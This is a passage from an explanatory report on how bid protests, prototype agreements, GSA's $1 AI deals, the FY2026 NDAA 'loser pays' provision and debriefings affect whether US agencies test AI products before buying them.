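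The study would be hard to do well. OMB's testing rules also arrived in 2025 and exclude national security systems, so testing in civilian agencies might have risen for an unrelated reason. Agencies can deliberately keep an order just under the threshold. Above all, researchers would have to find out which orders involved a test, probably by asking the agencies or reading their files.

Agencies' behavior after a protest is weaker evidence, but it involves real tests. USCIS was still using coding challenges in a competition that led to a 2026 ruling, years after NCI and Accenture had protested earlier ones. The Army followed its disputed 2018 demonstration with a stricter one. Both agencies had won at GAO, so these cases are little evidence of how an agency would respond if it tested products and lost. They do suggest that a protest alone needn't deter an agency from testing.

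### Prototypes and small orders

An agency that wants to avoid protests can choose a way of buying that leaves vendors less to challenge, such as an other transaction agreement. The Defense Department signed one with OpenAI in June 2025 to prototype advanced AI, and in July it announced similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Under each agreement, the department could pay up to $200 million.

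The department's use of these agreements doesn't show that it feared protests. GAO says in its April 2026 audit that agencies used agreements outside the procurement rules to develop more advanced AI capabilities. Such agreements are also faster and more flexible than ordinary contracts, so an agency would have reasons to use them even if nobody protested.

A prototype agreement could easily lead to more testing, since its purpose is to try a system before a larger purchase. The department has agreements with four developers, so it could give them all the same tasks and compare the results. No such comparison appears to have been published.

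If the department awards a prototype agreement competitively and the company completes the prototype successfully, the law allows a follow-on production contract without another competition. The definition of success then largely replaces the evaluation factors used in an ordinary purchase. Requiring the prototype to find 90% of the diagnoses in 500 unseen files, for example, would be a better test than most competitions provide. If the department skips the test and requires only a working system, it could end up with a large contract for a product that it never compared with a rival.

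These agreements also offer less protection from protests than they used to. The Missile Defense Agency excluded Raytheon from further work on a missile interceptor under an other transaction agreement, which in effect shut it out of a follow-on contract worth billions of dollars. Raytheon sued, and in 2025 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that it could hear the case. Hadeka expects the ruling to encourage more protests over follow-on contracts. If that happens, agencies would be wise to document prototype tests as carefully as they document tests for ordinary purchases.

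Agencies can also limit their exposure to protests by keeping orders below the threshold, which may soon rise. On July 17, 2026, GSA asked Congress to raise the civilian threshold from $10 million to $35 million and apply it to orders under the Multiple Award Schedule, according to PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays*. Vendors can currently protest Schedule orders of any size. If the disability agency bought its medical summaries through the Schedule, a losing vendor could now protest an order for $4 million, $6 million or $9 million, but GSA's proposal would rule out all three protests.

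In fiscal 2025, 359 of the 1,737 cases that GAO closed fell under its authority over orders. A higher threshold would therefore remove a noticeable share of protests, especially for AI, since the administration is steering agencies towards existing contracts. It is hard to predict whether agencies would then test more, because officials who avoid tests for fear of protests would have more freedom to run them, but those who keep good records only because a protest is possible would have less reason to do so.

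### The $1 AI deals

In August 2025, GSA agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their AI products to agencies for $1 a year. GSA did this by changing an existing Schedule contract held by Carahsoft, a reseller of both companies' products, rather than holding a new competition.

Ask Sage, which sells a generative AI platform to government, protested both agreements. According to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, the company complained that they broke commercial pricing rules, undermined competition and would make agencies dependent on one vendor. It also raised security concerns and argued that the changes went well beyond the scope of Carahsoft's contract.

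GAO dismissed the protests in December 2025 without deciding whether the allegations were true. GAO normally doesn't review changes to an existing contract, because they are a matter of contract administration. It makes an exception when a change is so large that it amounts to a new contract, but only an interested party can make that argument. Ask Sage sold through the same Carahsoft contract, so GAO treated it as a supplier and not as a potential bidder. Percipient.ai had lost in court for a similar reason four months earlier.

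Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, accused the government of "circumventing proper competition and contract law through exploitative loopholes". GAO's dismissal neither supports nor refutes his accusation, but it means that a company in Ask Sage's position has almost no way to make an agency show that it compared the products.

GSA's deals probably reduced testing before purchase and made testing afterwards much cheaper. GSA had no competing proposals to evaluate, so there was no source selection in which to test the products. OMB's requirement to test proposed products had not yet taken effect when GSA signed the deals. GSA may have tested the models separately, as it did with Grok, but agencies could sign up without running their own comparison.

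On the other hand, an agency that pays $1 can spend its money on the test. The disability agency could run both companies' models on 500 sealed files during the first year and would learn far more than from two proposals. But a very low price makes it tempting to skip the test, because the purchase seems too cheap to justify months of expert grading. After a year, staff may have built their work around one model, and the agency could face a much higher price without evidence that the model is better. It can reduce that risk by scheduling the comparison several months before the first year ends.

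The route GSA chose was nearly immune from challenge, but fear of a protest may have had nothing to do with the choice. Changing an existing contract is quick, and the companies were offering a very large discount.

### The "loser pays" provision

Congress has also tried to discourage weak protests directly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, contains a provision many people call "loser pays". The name is misleading because most losing protesters would pay nothing.

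The provision, section 875, targets incumbents, the companies that already hold the contract. When an incumbent loses the next competition and protests, the automatic pause often keeps it in the job, and the agency may extend its contract or give it a temporary "bridge" contract. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a widespread feeling, "whether true or not", that incumbents protest to earn money during the delay.

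*Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (Harrison, 2026) explains when the department may withhold money from an incumbent defence contractor that protests at GAO against a new contract for the same or similar work. If the department extends the old contract or awards a bridge contract because of the protest, it may withhold up to 5% of what it owes for that extra period. The incumbent loses the money only if GAO dismisses the protest because it has no reasonable legal or factual basis. If GAO considers the arguments and denies the protest, the incumbent should get the money back.

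Suppose an incumbent is paid $40 million a year, and its protest keeps it in place for the full 100 days. It would receive about $11 million for the extra work, and the department could withhold up to about $550,000. At a 10% profit margin, the company would make about $1.1 million. Even a baseless protest could therefore be profitable before legal fees, though GAO can dismiss such protests early, which would reduce both the profit and the penalty.

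The provision has been slow to take effect. The department had 180 days, until around June 16, 2026, to write the procedures, but PilieroMazza reported that summer that it had yet to propose a rule. Venable (2025) points out that Congress authorised the department to withhold payments but didn't expressly say when it must. The department will have to decide in its rule whether contracting officers can choose not to withhold payment. It will also have to decide how to treat protests that combine a baseless argument with a reasonable one, and those that GAO dismisses only because they arrived late.

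The Defense Department had wanted to go further, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth supported a power to recover or withhold profit from incumbents whose protests GAO dismisses for lack of facts or a legal basis. The House's first version of the bill would have made incumbents give up their profits after a dismissal, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*. The argument for such a penalty is that the pause benefits an incumbent whether or not its protest has merit, while the delay hurts the agency and the new winner.

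Opponents reply that there are few frivolous protests to deter. In *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology), three lawyers at Covington & Burling point to falling numbers of protests and a relief rate above 50%. Hadeka warns that badly designed penalties could discourage small and medium-sized companies from filing legitimate protests. In *The 5 Percent Squeeze*, Bartolanzo and Dolman argue that section 875 could do the same.

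Neither side knows what share of incumbents' protests GAO dismisses as baseless, which is the figure both need most. The 52% relief rate covers all protesters, and the other 48% includes both reasonable protests that GAO denied and hopeless ones. A vendor with a serious argument about a test shouldn't be at much risk under the new provision. But it can't be sure in advance how GAO will judge that argument, and a small company may not be able to do without 5% of its payments while it waits.

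The provision is unlikely to change how agencies test AI. It doesn't affect vendors trying to win an agency's work for the first time, who have as much reason as an incumbent to dispute a test. It also wouldn't have penalized the incumbents in the earlier disputes. Amentum held the Defense Intelligence Agency's existing contract, but GAO sustained its protest. Accenture was the incumbent at USCIS, and the provision doesn't cover civilian agencies. GSA has asked Congress to extend it to them, but even then it probably wouldn't have cost Accenture anything, because GAO considered the company's arguments before rejecting them.

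### Better explanations for losing vendors

An agency can also discourage protests by telling losing vendors more. Since March 2022, vendors that lose defence competitions have been able to ask follow-up questions after a debriefing, and on larger contracts they receive a redacted copy of the source selection decision. The Covington & Burling lawyers argue that this helps companies protest only when they have good reason. Hadeka also thinks fuller debriefings have shown promise in reducing protests.

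The timing is weak evidence that fuller debriefings reduce protests. Filings at GAO had already fallen 12% in fiscal 2021, before the new debriefings began, and the relief rate has barely moved since 2022. If fuller debriefings do reduce protests, civilian agencies could benefit too. The proposed FAR rule on agency-level protests would give some of their losing vendors similar information.

An agency that has tested the products can tell losing vendors more in a debriefing. A vendor has less reason to suspect unfair treatment if it sees a count of missed diagnoses under a published scoring rule than if it sees a rating of "some confidence" with two paragraphs of explanation. Some vendors would look for errors in the count, but others might accept that they had lost to a better product.
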